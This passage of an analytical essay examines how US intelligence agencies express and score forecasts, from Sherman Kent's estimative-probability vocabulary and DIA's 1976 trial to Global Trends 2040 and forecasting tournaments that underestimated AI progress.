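The committee approved the bill on 20 May 2026 by 14 votes to 3. The last action listed on LegiScan's tracking page, *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), is the committee's written report of 5 August, when the full Senate had not yet voted on the bill. The House committee approved its own version in July, according to Vance's *House FY2027 Intelligence Authorization Act Focuses on AI, Oversight and OSINT* (2026). The previous year's intelligence act became law as one division of the U.S. Congress' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025), so section 609 could pass inside a much larger bill, with little debate of its own.

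### Liberty and neutrality

The senators' reasons concerned the intelligence agencies' domestic activities, not forecasting. In the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), the Republican chairman, Tom Cotton, and four colleagues wrote that the agencies had drifted into "purely domestic activities" under President Biden. Their main example was the Department of Homeland Security's intelligence office, which in 2021 began to analyse domestic terrorism that had no foreign connection. Ron Wyden, a Democrat who voted against the bill, wrote that under the Trump administration the National Counterterrorism Center was expanding into domestic law enforcement in a way that "poses a real danger to Americans' rights".

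Cotton and Wyden blame different presidents but have much the same fear, and it has historical precedent. In the 1970s, a Senate inquiry known as the Church Committee found that the CIA had opened Americans' mail and kept files on opponents of the Vietnam War. Agencies with secret budgets and powerful means of surveillance are a bad choice for studying their own country's politics.

This is a very good argument against letting intelligence agencies collect information about Americans. It is a weaker argument against letting them analyze public facts, since nobody loses privacy when an analyst reads the Congressional Record. But it may be hard to keep analysis and collection separate, because an analyst whose job is to forecast what Congress will do will soon want better sources than newspapers.

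A better objection to the analysis itself is that it could endanger the agencies' neutrality, as the March 2026 threat assessment illustrates. In the foreword, ODNI wrote that border enforcement had been "especially successful due to President Trump sealing the U.S.–Mexico border". It also listed American strengths, including a capable military, a secure nuclear deterrent and two oceans.

The passage is not clearly an exception to the ban on assessing domestic politics, because it isn't about parties, elections or public opinion. But it does judge a US policy and credit the president by name, and the list of strengths is a small net assessment. In the main text, which is more careful, the agencies attribute a 56 percent fall in the weight of fentanyl seized at the border to American and Mexican pressure and to fighting among cartels. They add that the underlying causes of migration "remain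 largely unchanged".

A reader can't tell whether the analysts would have been free to write that the policy had failed, though the foreword may well be right that it worked. The president can fire the Director at will, and the NIC's two leaders had lost their jobs a year earlier over the finding on Venezuela. If an agency would praise a policy whether or not it succeeded, its praise is not evidence of success. Lifting the ban on domestic subjects would probably produce more passages like this one before it produced candid criticism.

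### Why the rule matters for AI

For most of the dangers the NIC studies, such as Russian missiles or Iranian centrifuges, the important decisions are made abroad. But the leading AI developers are American companies, and what they build, and how carefully, depends heavily on American investors, courts, regulators and elections. Even China's laboratories are partly reacting to American ones, so analysts can't fully explain what they do by studying China alone.

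The Senate Intelligence Committee's plans for AI follow the same boundary. The committee wants counterintelligence officials to brief American AI companies and to ask them, on a voluntary basis, about foreign theft, sabotage and misuse. It would also have the NIC write a report at least 90 days before the Commerce Department licenses certain AI exports, including the weights of American models (the numbers that a model learns in training). The committee's questions for that report are mostly about the recipient, including its export controls, its dealings with China and its intended uses of the technology. The NIC would have to consider what China could do with an American model, but not whether the same model was dangerous within the United States.

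That is a large gap, but the rule still allows the use of much of the evidence about technical progress, which is public and has nothing to do with party politics. In 2012 the NIC consulted national laboratories, NASA, and entrepreneurs and consultants in Silicon Valley for the 2030 report, so it was able to talk to American technologists about what they expected to build. Section 605 of the Senate bill would add to such contacts by having each of five agencies send two employees a year to work at organisations with experience of cutting-edge technology. That is only ten people a year, and the NIC is not one of the five agencies, but no rule would forbid those employees to use what they learned.

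Analysts can also get around the ban with conditional forecasts. Suppose they estimate a 30 percent chance of some dangerous AI capability by 2035 if Congress passes no limits, and a 10 percent chance if it passes strict ones. They can publish both numbers without predicting what Congress will do. An official who thinks strict limits have a one in four chance of passing can then calculate an overall risk of 25 percent (0.75 × 30 + 0.25 × 10). The official may well be a better judge of Congress than the analyst. The 2012 chapter already described one outcome for a restored America and another for a weak one, but gave no probabilities.

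Conditional forecasts work badly when the government itself is the problem. The most useful warning may be that Congress will not act in time, but an agency under the president's control can hardly write that about domestic politics. The Government Accountability Office and the Congressional Research Service are better placed to give this warning because they work for Congress, can study American companies and laws, and have no power to spy.

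## Probabilities in intelligence reports: the Defense Intelligence Agency's 1976 experiment

In March 1951 the US intelligence agencies warned in a National Intelligence Estimate that an attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". A few days later the chairman of the State Department's policy planning staff asked Sherman Kent what odds the authors had in mind. Kent said his own were about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This jolted the chairman, who had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent put the same question to his colleagues on the Board of National Estimates, who had all agreed to the wording. Their answers ranged from 20 to 80 percent.

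Kent published the story in 1964 in *Words of Estimative Probability*. The board members had all been able to sign the sentence because they each read it differently. Kent was most shaken that they had failed to communicate with each other, let alone with their readers. It was their 29th estimate, and he wondered how many of the others had the same fault.

### Poets and mathematicians

Kent and Max Foster, a lawyer on the board, tried to match words to odds. They first assigned a number to each of 11 phrases, then saw that the evidence could never support such fine distinctions. Their second table had only five levels. "Probable" meant 75 percent, give or take about 12, and "almost certain" meant 93 percent, give or take about 6. Two similar phrases covered the low end, and "chances about even" covered the middle.

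They kept "possible" out of the five steps. Kent wanted analysts to save it for important events that were neither certain nor impossible, but whose odds they had no basis to estimate, and never to put "serious" or "distinct" in front of it. He hoped the word alone would prompt readers to make contingency plans, but warned that listing too many minor possibilities could make readers less alert.

Kent also noticed a problem that matters a good deal for warning. In his scheme, an event with a 30 percent chance is "improbable," but if the event is important, a 30 percent chance is highly significant. A reader who sees only "improbable" will probably be more reassured than the author intended. For such cases, he recommended adding a few more words.

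Many of Kent's colleagues resisted a fixed vocabulary for probabilities. Kent called them "poets", a name he admitted was mildly disapproving, and counted himself among the "mathematicians". The poets thought that a writer on human affairs could convey only a general sense of likelihood, and one of them accused him of trying to give language "a bogus precision". Their best argument was that many readers were poets too, and would miss an exact meaning however carefully the author had chosen the word. Kent agreed, but added, "I am not reconciled; I deplore it." He gave up trying to get the agencies to adopt the vocabulary and settled for pestering his colleagues about it.

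In the same issue of the CIA's journal, Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* reported a survey on the dispute. He asked intelligence analysts, and policy staff at the White House, the State Department and the Pentagon, what percentage they attached to each of 41 expressions. He received answers from 240 analysts and 63 policy officers. For 16 of the expressions, at least 70 percent of respondents came within 10 percentage points of the most common answer, which Wark counted as a consensus.

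| Expression | Analysts' most common answer | Policy officers' most common answer | Analysts within 10 points of their most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certainly | 90 | 90 | 99% |
| Highly likely | 90 | 80 | 80% |
| Probably | 75 | 70 | 90% |
| Unlikely | 20 | 20 | 80% |
| Possibly | 50 | 50 | 53% |
| Serious possibility | 60 | 70 | 49% |

These results support Kent on the main point, since people broadly agreed on "probably" and "unlikely". They also show that he was right to worry about "serious possibility", on which the analysts' answers had two separate peaks. Wark reported that policy officers consistently gave lower odds than analysts, but the gap was usually 10 points or less, and on "serious possibility" the policy officers gave higher odds.

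Only one of the 303 people who replied thought that none of the expressions could be given a number. Wark suspected that many who disliked the idea of assigning numbers had not bothered to reply. Respondents also disagreed about timing. Some took "the next few years" to mean two to three years, and others took it to mean two to five.

### Why the Pentagon wanted percentages

Readers had to use Kent's table to translate words back into odds. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which supplies the Pentagon with intelligence on foreign armed forces, later tried printing the odds in its reports. Marchio (2014), in *If the Weatherman Can*, reconstructed the attempt from declassified files and interviews with two people who had worked at the agency.

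The pressure came from the people who used the reports. President Nixon's White House had a low opinion of the agencies' work, and Henry Kissinger once said that newspaper analysis was better than anything he read in intelligence publications. In 1971 Nixon set up a committee to evaluate intelligence from its users' point of view. Its working-level chairman, Andrew Marshall, told the agencies in 1973 that their methods of conveying uncertainty were "unsatisfactory" and sent them a paper from the RAND Corporation, a research institute, on how to express uncertainty in numbers.

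Robert Ellsworth, a senior Pentagon official, and his aide Anthony Cordesman pressed hardest. In 1975 Cordesman complained that the agencies buried the limits of their evidence in footnotes and annexes, did not separate conclusions based on intelligence from views that merely seemed logical, and failed to quantify uncertainty. He was more concerned with knowing which parts of a report he could rely on than with getting bolder forecasts.

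DIA was also unusually receptive. Lieutenant General Daniel Graham, who ran it until shortly before the trial, had worked under Kent, and DIA had printed Kent's table inside the covers of its estimates. Samuel Wilson, who took over the agency in May 1976, told Marchio the idea was Graham's. Both men thought "if the weatherman could use numbers", intelligence analysts could be more precise too.

### The trial and its end

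In January 1976, DIA analysts began adding a percentage and a letter to their main judgments in selected Defense Intelligence Notices and Appraisals, and in some of the agency's longer estimates. The percentage, such as 30 or 90, was the chance that the judgment was right. The letter showed their confidence in the source material: A for high, B for medium and C for low.

At the end of the trial, DIA asked 750 readers of the notices what they thought, and 128 replied. Most favoured the percentages. They said the numbers increased their confidence in the information and in DIA's judgment, and made briefings based on the material more credible. They had "little enthusiasm" for the letters. They thought expressions of uncertainty were most useful in reports on current events, somewhat less useful in estimates of the future, and least useful in basic reference work.

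The response rate was only 17 percent, and people who liked the experiment may have been more willing to fill in the form. Even this fairly sympathetic group found numbers less helpful for the future than for current events, which weakens the case for giving odds in a report about 2040. But the readers were judging what helped them in their daily work, not what would warn them of a distant danger.

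Several of the analysts warned that a percentage could suggest precision that neither the data nor "an analyst's 'hunch'" justified. Don Mathis, who wrote notices at the time, recalled that putting percentages on judgments "did not always work well". He blamed insufficient training and the agency's failure to consistently track the accuracy of its judgments.

Because of this second failure, the comparison with weather forecasting did not hold. A forecaster who gives a 30 percent chance of rain on a hundred days can count how often it rained. If it rained on 60 of them, she knows her numbers are too low and can correct them. A DIA analyst who wrote "30 percent" but never learned how often such judgments came true lacked the feedback that makes weather forecasters good.

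DIA went ahead anyway in July 1976, dropping the letters and starting to put percentages on all major judgments in its notices. The practice lasted at least until August 1977 and probably for about two years more. In a 1978 survey by the White House budget office, one group of Pentagon customers singled out the percentages for praise.

Marchio found no document that settles why the practice ended, but he gives most weight to its sponsors' departure. The committee from Nixon's time disappeared in 1976, Ellsworth left in January 1977, and Wilson retired that August. The practice faded while Eugene Tighe was director, from September 1977 to 1981. Tighe had also been acting director when the trial began, and in 1975 he had said he doubted whether expressing uncertainty explicitly "could be done or would be useful".

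Few readers outside the Pentagon seem to have regretted the end of the experiment. For a study published in April 1977, CIA researchers drew on interviews with 97 producers and consumers of intelligence. They found little concern about words such as "probably", even though people admitted that the words meant different things to different readers. Nobody recommended following the example of the numerical experiments. One CIA employee who took a course in statistics for analysts found no support in his office for using any of it in political analysis.

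The experiment ended without anyone showing whether the probabilities were good or bad, because DIA had measured whether readers liked them and not whether they were right.

Numerical probabilities reappeared occasionally in later estimates. A 1983 estimate on the Soviet space programme defined five levels of probability, from under 10 percent to over 90. At least four estimates between 1992 and 1994 gave percentages or betting odds. The agencies had been having much the same argument about numbers for sixty years when, in 2011, the National Research Council, a scientific body that advises the government, urged them to attach numerical probabilities to forecasts "whenever possible".

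### Today's table, and the difference between likelihood and confidence

The agencies settled on a compromise in 2015. ODNI's Analytic Standards (ICD 203), which the Senate's 2027 bill would write into law, requires analysts who express likelihood to use a term from one of two sets. Each term has a range of percentages. Kent's idea thus finally became policy, with seven steps instead of five.

| First set of terms | Second set of terms | ICD 203 range | Kent's nearest phrase and range |
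|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% | Almost certainly not, 2–12% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% | None |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% | Probably not, 20–40% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% | Chances about even, 40–60% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% | Probable, 63–87% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% | None |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% | Almost certain, 87–99% |

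Analysts should not mix the two sets without a note saying the terms are equivalent. The table does not include "possible" or "may."

Analysts may not follow the table closely. In The Cipher Brief's *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick*, a former analyst who had written and edited thousands of assessments recalled that only "a tiny percentage" used the framework. He wanted four bands instead of seven, partly because he thought nobody could judge human behaviour to within five percentage points. Only the lowest and highest bands are that narrow, and "likely" covers 55 to 80 percent. His experience is still evidence that people can write "likely" every day without thinking of that range.

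Likelihood is the chance that something will happen. Confidence is how good the basis for that judgment is, including the sources, the reasoning and the analyst's grasp of the subject. Someone who has tossed a coin a thousand times may say with high confidence that it has a 50 percent chance of landing heads. Someone who has only glanced at the coin may give the same number, but she should have low confidence in it and change it a great deal if she then sees ten heads in a row. An official given a low-confidence judgment often has reason to look for more evidence before doing anything expensive.

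Probability and confidence are not fully independent, however. A National Intelligence University paper, completed in 2019 and released by ODNI in 2024, illustrates this with two invented countries. An analyst can reasonably say that Sylvania will "probably" invade Freedonia tomorrow and have moderate confidence in that judgment. But it makes no sense to say with low confidence that Sylvania will "almost certainly" invade, because weak evidence cannot justify near certainty. For the same reason, somebody who knows very little about a danger cannot justifiably call it remote.

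Officials have long confused confidence with likelihood. After complaints from senior readers, a deputy director of national intelligence ordered in 2013 that the NIC's products and the President's Daily Brief state the two separately, and the 2015 standards forbid analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. Even so, according to the university paper, agencies were still issuing new guidance in late 2018, and analysts seemed to choose "moderate" confidence by default for most products. DIA's readers had shown little interest in a letter indicating confidence in 1976, and it isn't clear that later readers found the word more useful.

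### Likelihood in Global Trends 2040

The technology chapter of the National Intelligence Council's *Global Trends 2040* uses much of the standard vocabulary: greater connectivity "almost certainly" will make people and institutions more vulnerable to cyberattack, and commercial companies "probably" will offer repairs and refuelling in orbit. Many other forecasts in the chapter use "will" without a qualifier, such as the forecast that AI "will transform almost all industries". Nine in ten of the analysts in Wark's survey took "will" to mean 100 percent, or close to it.

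The National Intelligence Council drops this vocabulary in *Scenarios for 2040*, which describes five scenarios built from three questions: how severe the world's common problems become, how states and other actors deal with one another, and what states prioritize. In three of the scenarios, change is gradual and rivalry between the United States and China dominates. In the other two, a severe global shock upsets the existing order. The Council calls all five "plausible, distinctive, and illustrative" and doesn't indicate whether it thinks any of them is more likely than the rest.

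The official explanation, given in the foreword, is that the scenarios serve "to widen the aperture" and do not predict. The National Intelligence Council conceded there that the report was more speculative than most intelligence assessments, but said its authors still relied on the fundamentals of their tradecraft.

The National Intelligence Council took a similar position in earlier editions. In 2012 it said that predicting the future "would be an impossible feat". It still made one judgment of likelihood about that edition's four alternative worlds, writing that "the future will probably consist of elements from all the scenarios". If that is right, none of the four was likely to come true as written.

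### The planners' case

The NIC was following a well-established school of scenario planning. *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios* (Millett, 2014) summarised objections to probabilities that scenario planners had been making for about 35 years. These planners want an organisation to prepare for several futures, and they fear that once scenarios carry probabilities, managers will treat them as forecasts and plan only for the likeliest. They argue that the least likely scenario may be the most dangerous, and so deserve more attention than the likeliest. They also think that probabilities imply too much precision and distract people from the story.

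Scenarios can be useful without odds. For the 2017 edition, according to New Security Beat, the NIC's team drew up a "stunningly long" list of assumptions behind US foreign policy and wrote scenarios about what might happen if some of them failed. An official can learn from such a scenario that a plan depends on an ally staying friendly, for example, without knowing how likely the ally is to turn hostile. *How To Make Scenario Planning Stick* (MIT Sloan Management Review, 2026) similarly argues that managers can use scenarios to test a strategy against several futures, including ones shaped by forces they do not yet understand.

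Kent's practice also offers some support. When customers insisted on figures that nobody could estimate, his office sometimes supplied them under the label "intelligence assumptions for planning". It printed a warning in red on one set of tables in case someone separated them from the text. Those tables showed how a foreign power might divide a future stockpile of nuclear material among weapons that did not yet exist. Scenarios for 2040 are also assumptions for planning, though less alarming ones.

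But other planners do give odds. EBSCO's *Scenario Planning* describes an intuitive school, which develops stories through discussion and imagination, and a formal school, which uses computer models to assign probabilities; the NIC chose the intuitive one.

The intuitive school also has trouble avoiding numbers. Millett reports that it advises people to treat all the scenarios as equally likely, which already assigns them probabilities. If the NIC's five scenarios covered every possible future, each would have a 20 percent chance, and the two that begin with a severe global shock would have 40 percent between them. The NIC never suggested such probabilities, but a reader may still infer them by giving similar weight to five chapters of similar length.

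### Six conditions at 80 percent

The planners are partly right, as some arithmetic shows. Suppose a story about 2040 needs six things to happen, and each has an 80 percent chance once the ones before it have happened. The chance of the whole story is 0.8 multiplied by itself six times, or about 26 percent, which falls in ODNI's "unlikely" band even though every step is likely. A seventh step at 80 percent would lower the chance to 21 percent, even if the extra detail made the story more vivid and easier to believe.

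Kent had noticed a small version of this in his colleagues' prose. If "we believe" and "likely" each mean 75 percent, then "we believe it likely" should mean about 56 percent. No author intended that, so Kent proposed ignoring the "we believe".

The story's overall probability also depends heavily on the estimate for each step. At 70 percent a step the story has a 12 percent chance, and at 90 percent it has a 53 percent chance. Nobody can reliably tell 70 percent from 90 when judging how governments will behave in the late 2030s. So the planners are right that a single figure for a detailed story would be falsely precise. They are probably also right that readers would misuse it. Some would dismiss a story with a 26 percent chance, including its first step, which has an 80 percent chance. Others would see that 26 percent was the highest of the five figures and plan for that story alone, although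 there is about a three in four chance that it won't happen.

Officials, however, generally need to know how likely the dangerous event in a story is, rather than whether the whole story will come true. The same event can usually come about in other ways. Suppose that the six-step story ends in a collapse of world trade, and that if the story fails at any step, trade still collapses for other reasons one time in three. The chance of a collapse is then 0.26 + (0.74 × 0.33), or about 50 percent, which is nearly twice the chance of the whole story.

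An analyst can estimate that broader chance directly, without multiplying a chain of guesses. The estimate will still be rough, so she might give a range such as "between 20 and 45 percent", which is what "unlikely" means in ODNI's table and does not seem too precise. She would also have to define the event well enough for someone to check it, for example as "a fall of a third in the volume of world trade within two years" rather than "a severe global shock". The NIC could have published a few such judgments beside its five stories without ranking the stories.

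### What the reader loses

The technology chapter briefly discusses existential risks, threats that could damage life on a global scale. The National Intelligence Council lists "runaway AI" among them, along with engineered pandemics, nanotechnology weapons and nuclear war. It calls them "low-probability, high-impact events" that are hard to forecast and expensive to prepare for.

"Low-probability," which is not one of ODNI's terms, could reasonably mean 1 percent or 15 percent, and the expected harm is fifteen times as great at 15 percent. An official who read only "low-probability" would not know whether to prepare for the disaster in the earlier example, which was worth preparing for at any chance above 10 percent.

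The phrase also fits poorly with the admission that such events are difficult to forecast, because calling something improbable is a forecast. If the NIC had good grounds for that forecast, it could have given a range of probabilities. Otherwise, it would have been more honest to follow Kent's rule and call runaway AI "possible" without saying how likely it was. The NIC may have meant only to describe a familiar class of risks, but readers could easily take the phrase as an assessment.

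Without a probability range, readers also can't see when a judgment has changed. If the NIC had estimated the probability of some dangerous AI capability at 3 percent in 2017 and 12 percent in 2021, the increase itself would have been a warning, even if neither estimate was very good. ODNI's seventh standard, on explaining how a judgment has changed since earlier analysis, is hard to apply when the earlier judgment was only that something was "plausible".

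Without explicit numbers, analysts also cannot "evaluate the accuracy of their analyses over time", the National Research Council warned in 2011 in a passage quoted by Marchio. This applies less well to forecasts for 2040 than to DIA's notices, because the outcomes take so long to arrive. An office could still attach probabilities to signs expected within two or four years and check them before writing its next edition. Forecasting tournaments offer some evidence about how accurate its probabilities on AI would have been.

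The norm against giving probabilities for scenarios does little to explain why Global Trends 2040 gives no estimate of how likely transformative AI is. None of its five scenarios is about AI, so probabilities for all five would not have provided one. The natural place for an estimate was the technology chapter, which uses "likely" and "almost certainly" freely. That chapter has a chart of machine intelligence that runs to 2060 and includes airplane autopilots and spam filters. The note next to artificial general intelligence, meaning a system that matches or exceeds human understanding and learning, reads "emergence and capability are unclear". Global Trends 2040 could have called such a system "unlikely by 2040" and explained that this meant a chance of between one in five and nearly one in two.

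## Whether numerical forecasts would have warned of advanced AI: two forecasting tournaments

In 2012 the political scientist Michael Horowitz and the psychologist Philip Tetlock, both professors at the University of Pennsylvania, urged the NIC to make numerical forecasts that could be scored for accuracy. Their article appeared in the magazine *Foreign Policy*, and The Monkey Cage's *Improving Intelligence Forecasting* (2012) reprints a long extract. Two tournaments have tested how well people make such forecasts. In one, which the intelligence community paid for, volunteers forecast international politics surprisingly well. In the other, held in 2022, both specialists and forecasters with excellent records underestimated AI progress.

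### The case for keeping score

Horowitz and Tetlock doubted that anyone could forecast much better than chance 15 to 20 years ahead, and wrote that even at five years most experts barely outdo "dart-throwing chimps". They did not think Global Trends was careless work.

Tetlock had spent two decades collecting the evidence for this. As The Washington Times (2012) summarised his study, 284 experts made roughly 28,000 predictions, which were only slightly more accurate than chance and less accurate than simple extrapolation. When the experts said they were 80 or 90 percent confident, they were often right only 60 or 70 percent of the time. "Foxes", who knew a little about many things and were modest about what they could foresee, made better forecasts than "hedgehogs", who were deeply devoted to one subject.

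Some Global Trends forecasts were wrong. In 1997 the NIC expected that within 15 years North Korea would be transformed and military tension on the peninsula would end. The next edition, written after the boom of the late 1990s, predicted that the world economy would be growing as fast in 2015 as it had in the 1960s. Horowitz thought the most common fault in such reports was treating current conventional wisdom as a blueprint. But the NIC also correctly predicted in 1997 that Saddam Hussein would no longer rule Iraq by 2010.

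A few hits and misses are weak evidence of skill, because a forecast with a 70 percent chance of coming true will still fail three times in ten. So Horowitz and Tetlock wanted explicit probabilities, and experiments to find out which methods made them more accurate. They argued that the NIC should run the experiments even if it was 80 or 90 percent sure that it had no room to improve. Even with a 10 percent chance of working, a $5 million experiment is worth running if success would be worth more than $50 million, and the government routinely makes decisions worth billions.

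Duck of Minerva's *Can’t stop thinking about tomorrow…* (2012), a reply on an international relations blog, questions whether successful forecasting would be worth anything. Policymakers have their own views of the future and may ignore a slightly better forecast, or trust it too much. And if a government acts on a warning and averts the danger, the forecast will look wrong. Analysts can deal with this last problem by forecasting what will happen if policy stays the same, but they can't do much about policymakers who ignore them.

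Tetlock used the term "accountability ping-pong" for one likely reaction to criticism, in which forecasters respond to a bad prediction by refusing to make any more. The NIC's statement in December 2012 that predicting the future was impossible looks a little like this, though the NIC had never promised predictions.

### The intelligence community's own tournament

The agencies were already paying for research on numerical forecasting. From 2011 to 2015, their research arm, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), ran four annual tournaments called Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE). Five university teams competed to find the best way to get probabilities from a crowd and combine them. IARPA gave every team the same questions, about 100 to 150 a year according to Horowitz in *Good judgment in forecasting international affairs and an invitation for season 3*.

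IARPA measured accuracy with the Brier score. For each possible outcome, one takes the gap between the forecast and the result, counting the result as 1 if the outcome happened and 0 if it did not. One then squares the gaps and adds them up. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019), in *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*, use the example of a forecaster who gives Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, a 60 percent chance of staying in power until a certain date and a 40 percent chance of losing it:

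- If he stays, the score is (1 − 0.6)² + (0 − 0.4)² = 0.32.
- If he goes, it is (0 − 0.6)² + (1 − 0.4)² = 0.72.

(They print half of each total, apparently by mistake.) Zero is a perfect score and 2 is the worst possible. Someone who always says 50 percent scores 0.5. Someone who had given Assad a 90 percent chance of staying would score 0.02 if he stayed and 1.62 if he went, so confidence improves the score only when it is justified.

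The Good Judgment Project, which included Mellers and Tetlock, won by a wide margin every year. Thousands of volunteers gave it over a million probabilities for more than 500 events. The team recruited talented people, trained them in probability and put them in groups. It also moved the top 2 percent, whom it called superforecasters, into groups of their own. They stayed accurate over hundreds of questions instead of slipping back the next year, as they should have if their success had been luck. The habit that best predicted forecasters' accuracy was updating their forecasts often.

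Mellers's team also used the forecasts to test the old complaint that numbers give a "bogus precision". They rounded the forecasts to seven steps, like those in ODNI's likelihood table, and scored them again. Errors grew by only 1 or 2 percent for forecasters overall, but by 6 to 40 percent for superforecasters, as Mellers told a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Forecasting and Anticipatory Thinking* (2018). The superforecasters' finer distinctions had made their forecasts more accurate, at least on this kind of question.

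### Why success at short range says little about 2040

ACE's questions had time horizons of months. One from September 2011 was who would be inaugurated as president of Russia in 2012. Another, described in Gardner's *Building a better forecast*, was whether a foreign force would fire on, invade or enter Iran before 1 September 2012. Forecasters can learn from their results on such questions many times a year, while someone who forecasts twenty years ahead may see the results of one or two rounds in a career.

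In *The Limits of Prediction*, an essay in the CIA's journal, intelligence analyst Bobby W. (2019) defends the agencies on these grounds. He writes that analysts do well when they extrapolate from the present, but that their accuracy drops steeply beyond a few years and they cannot predict when a sudden break will come. He recommends that they spend less effort on predicting and more on explaining what could lead to different futures and which signs to watch for. This would still help with warning, because a useful warning needs to include signs to watch for.

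The team's way of combining forecasts could also have hidden an early warning about AI. Its algorithm averaged the forecasts as odds, then usually pushed the result away from 50 percent, on the theory that a crowd knows more than its average member. If the algorithm squared the odds, for example, a crowd average of 70 percent (odds of 7 to 3) would become about 84 percent (49 to 9). This works well when people have different information about the same question. But for the 18 agencies in the earlier example, 17 of them at 5 percent and one at 40, it would give about 0.4 percent, far below what any agency believes. The real algorithm gave extra weight to people with good records, which would help the lone agency only if it already had a good record.

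The Brier score has a similar weakness with rare dangers. Suppose a disaster has a true chance of 10 percent. An analyst who says 10 percent can expect a score of 0.18, and a colleague who says 1 percent can expect an only slightly worse 0.196. Nine times out of ten, the colleague will score better. The difference between 1 and 10 percent may be all that matters to an official deciding whether to prepare. An office that promoted people on their scores over a few dozen questions could easily promote the less accurate forecaster.

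Gary Klein, a psychologist who spoke at the same workshop as Mellers, thought it a mistake to evaluate analysts only on accuracy. He wanted the agencies to stop suppressing the insights they already had. He described an analyst who noticed that the conditions keeping East and West Germany apart had changed and warned his superiors that the country could reunify. They published his paper with so many caveats that little of his argument remained. Klein blamed the organisation for suppressing the insight, but the story also supports using numbers, because caveats can obscure a bold sentence more easily than "a 15 percent chance".

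### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock helped found, held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022 to learn whether people who were good at short-range questions held particular views about long-range dangers. Its 169 participants included 80 superforecasters, and the rest were mostly specialists in AI, climate change, nuclear war or pandemics. They answered questions with deadlines from a few years away to the end of the century, and tried to persuade one another.

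By mid-2025 it could score 38 of the 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to four AI results that then happened:

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, an exam across many academic subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
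| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups gave each result less than a 50% chance of happening, and the superforecasters were further off every time. The four mistakes are probably related, because anyone who underestimated the general pace of progress in language models would have been wrong about all four results.

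The official in the earlier example prepares for anything with more than a 10 percent chance of happening. Relying on the experts, this official would have been ready for every result except the Olympiad medal, but relying on the superforecasters, only for the reading test. Test scores are not disasters, but a government watching for transformative AI would have wanted advance warning of them.

Both groups were too optimistic about green technology, so the superforecasters' problem was not a general reluctance to believe in new technology. Their median forecast for the cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity in 2024 was $4.50 a kilogram, and the experts' was $3.50. The actual cost was $7.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the median forecasts were 0.32 million for superforecasters and 0.60 million for experts. Raising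 every forecast of technical progress would have made the AI forecasts more accurate and the green technology forecasts less accurate.

Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. On ACE's scale, treating the Olympiad as a yes-or-no question, the superforecasters' 2.3 percent would score 1.91 and the experts' 8.6 percent would score 1.67, both very poor scores. Spread over 38 questions, the difference between them changes the average by less than 0.01. A group can therefore have a respectable overall record and still be badly wrong about the one subject on which a warning was needed.

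Individual forecasters in both groups also failed to beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but it also failed to beat the trend rule. The institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events or slow-moving quantities. The result does not show that a trend line would have predicted the progress in AI.

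The tournament took place more than a year after the NIC published Global Trends 2040, when participants had seen more of what language models could do. If the NIC had asked superforecasters for numerical forecasts in early 2021, it would probably have published low numbers. Readers would have known how low the forecasts were and could have disagreed with them, but the numbers probably would not have alarmed a president.

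### Whether forecasters learn from the error

Numerical forecasts do make it possible to notice and correct such a mistake. Suppose that in 2022 an official trusts the two groups equally. The experts gave the Olympiad result a probability of 8.6 percent and the superforecasters 2.3 percent, a ratio of nearly four to one. Once the result is known, Bayes' rule implies that the official should put about 79 percent of their trust in the experts. The tournament also asked whether Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on superintelligence, would affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1 percent chance and experts 9 percent. The official's estimate, weighted by trust in each group, should therefore rise from 5 percent to about 7 percent.

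That change is modest, and it may still give the experts too much credit. Across the tournament, people's accuracy on short-range questions was almost uncorrelated with their views on long-range risks. The institute concluded that the scores give only limited evidence about whose views on the distant future to believe. More questions come due in 2030 and may provide better evidence.

People do not always learn from their scores, either. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes an experiment by the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt, who tracked forecasts of AI test results from 2021 to 2023. At first both AI experts and superforecasters guessed too low, and performance on the MATH test fell in "the far right tail" of what they had predicted. By the second year machine learning researchers had improved, but superforecasters still guessed too low,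 even though ACE had picked them out partly for changing their minds.

Steinhardt's result supports asking specialists for forecasts and doing so often. The 2022 tournament stopped taking updates on 31 October, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so it did not measure how quickly participants would have reacted. Global Trends had no process for revising forecasts between editions. Annual forecasts of a few AI milestones, with outcomes known within 6 to 24 months, would have exposed the error by 2023. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends tournaments on that timetable. The Forecasting Research Institute has also announced a panel of experts who will forecast AI progress repeatedly.

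### How scenarios inflate probabilities

Tetlock also tested scenarios, the method the NIC prefers. In experiments he describes in *Expert Political Judgment*, specialists worked through detailed scenarios about the futures of Canada and Japan and then gave probabilities. The scenarios made many different outcomes seem more likely at once, so the specialists gave mutually exclusive outcomes probabilities that added up to more than 100 percent, which is impossible. Foxes, who were usually the better forecasters, were more prone to this error than hedgehogs, probably because they found it easier to imagine each scenario coming true.

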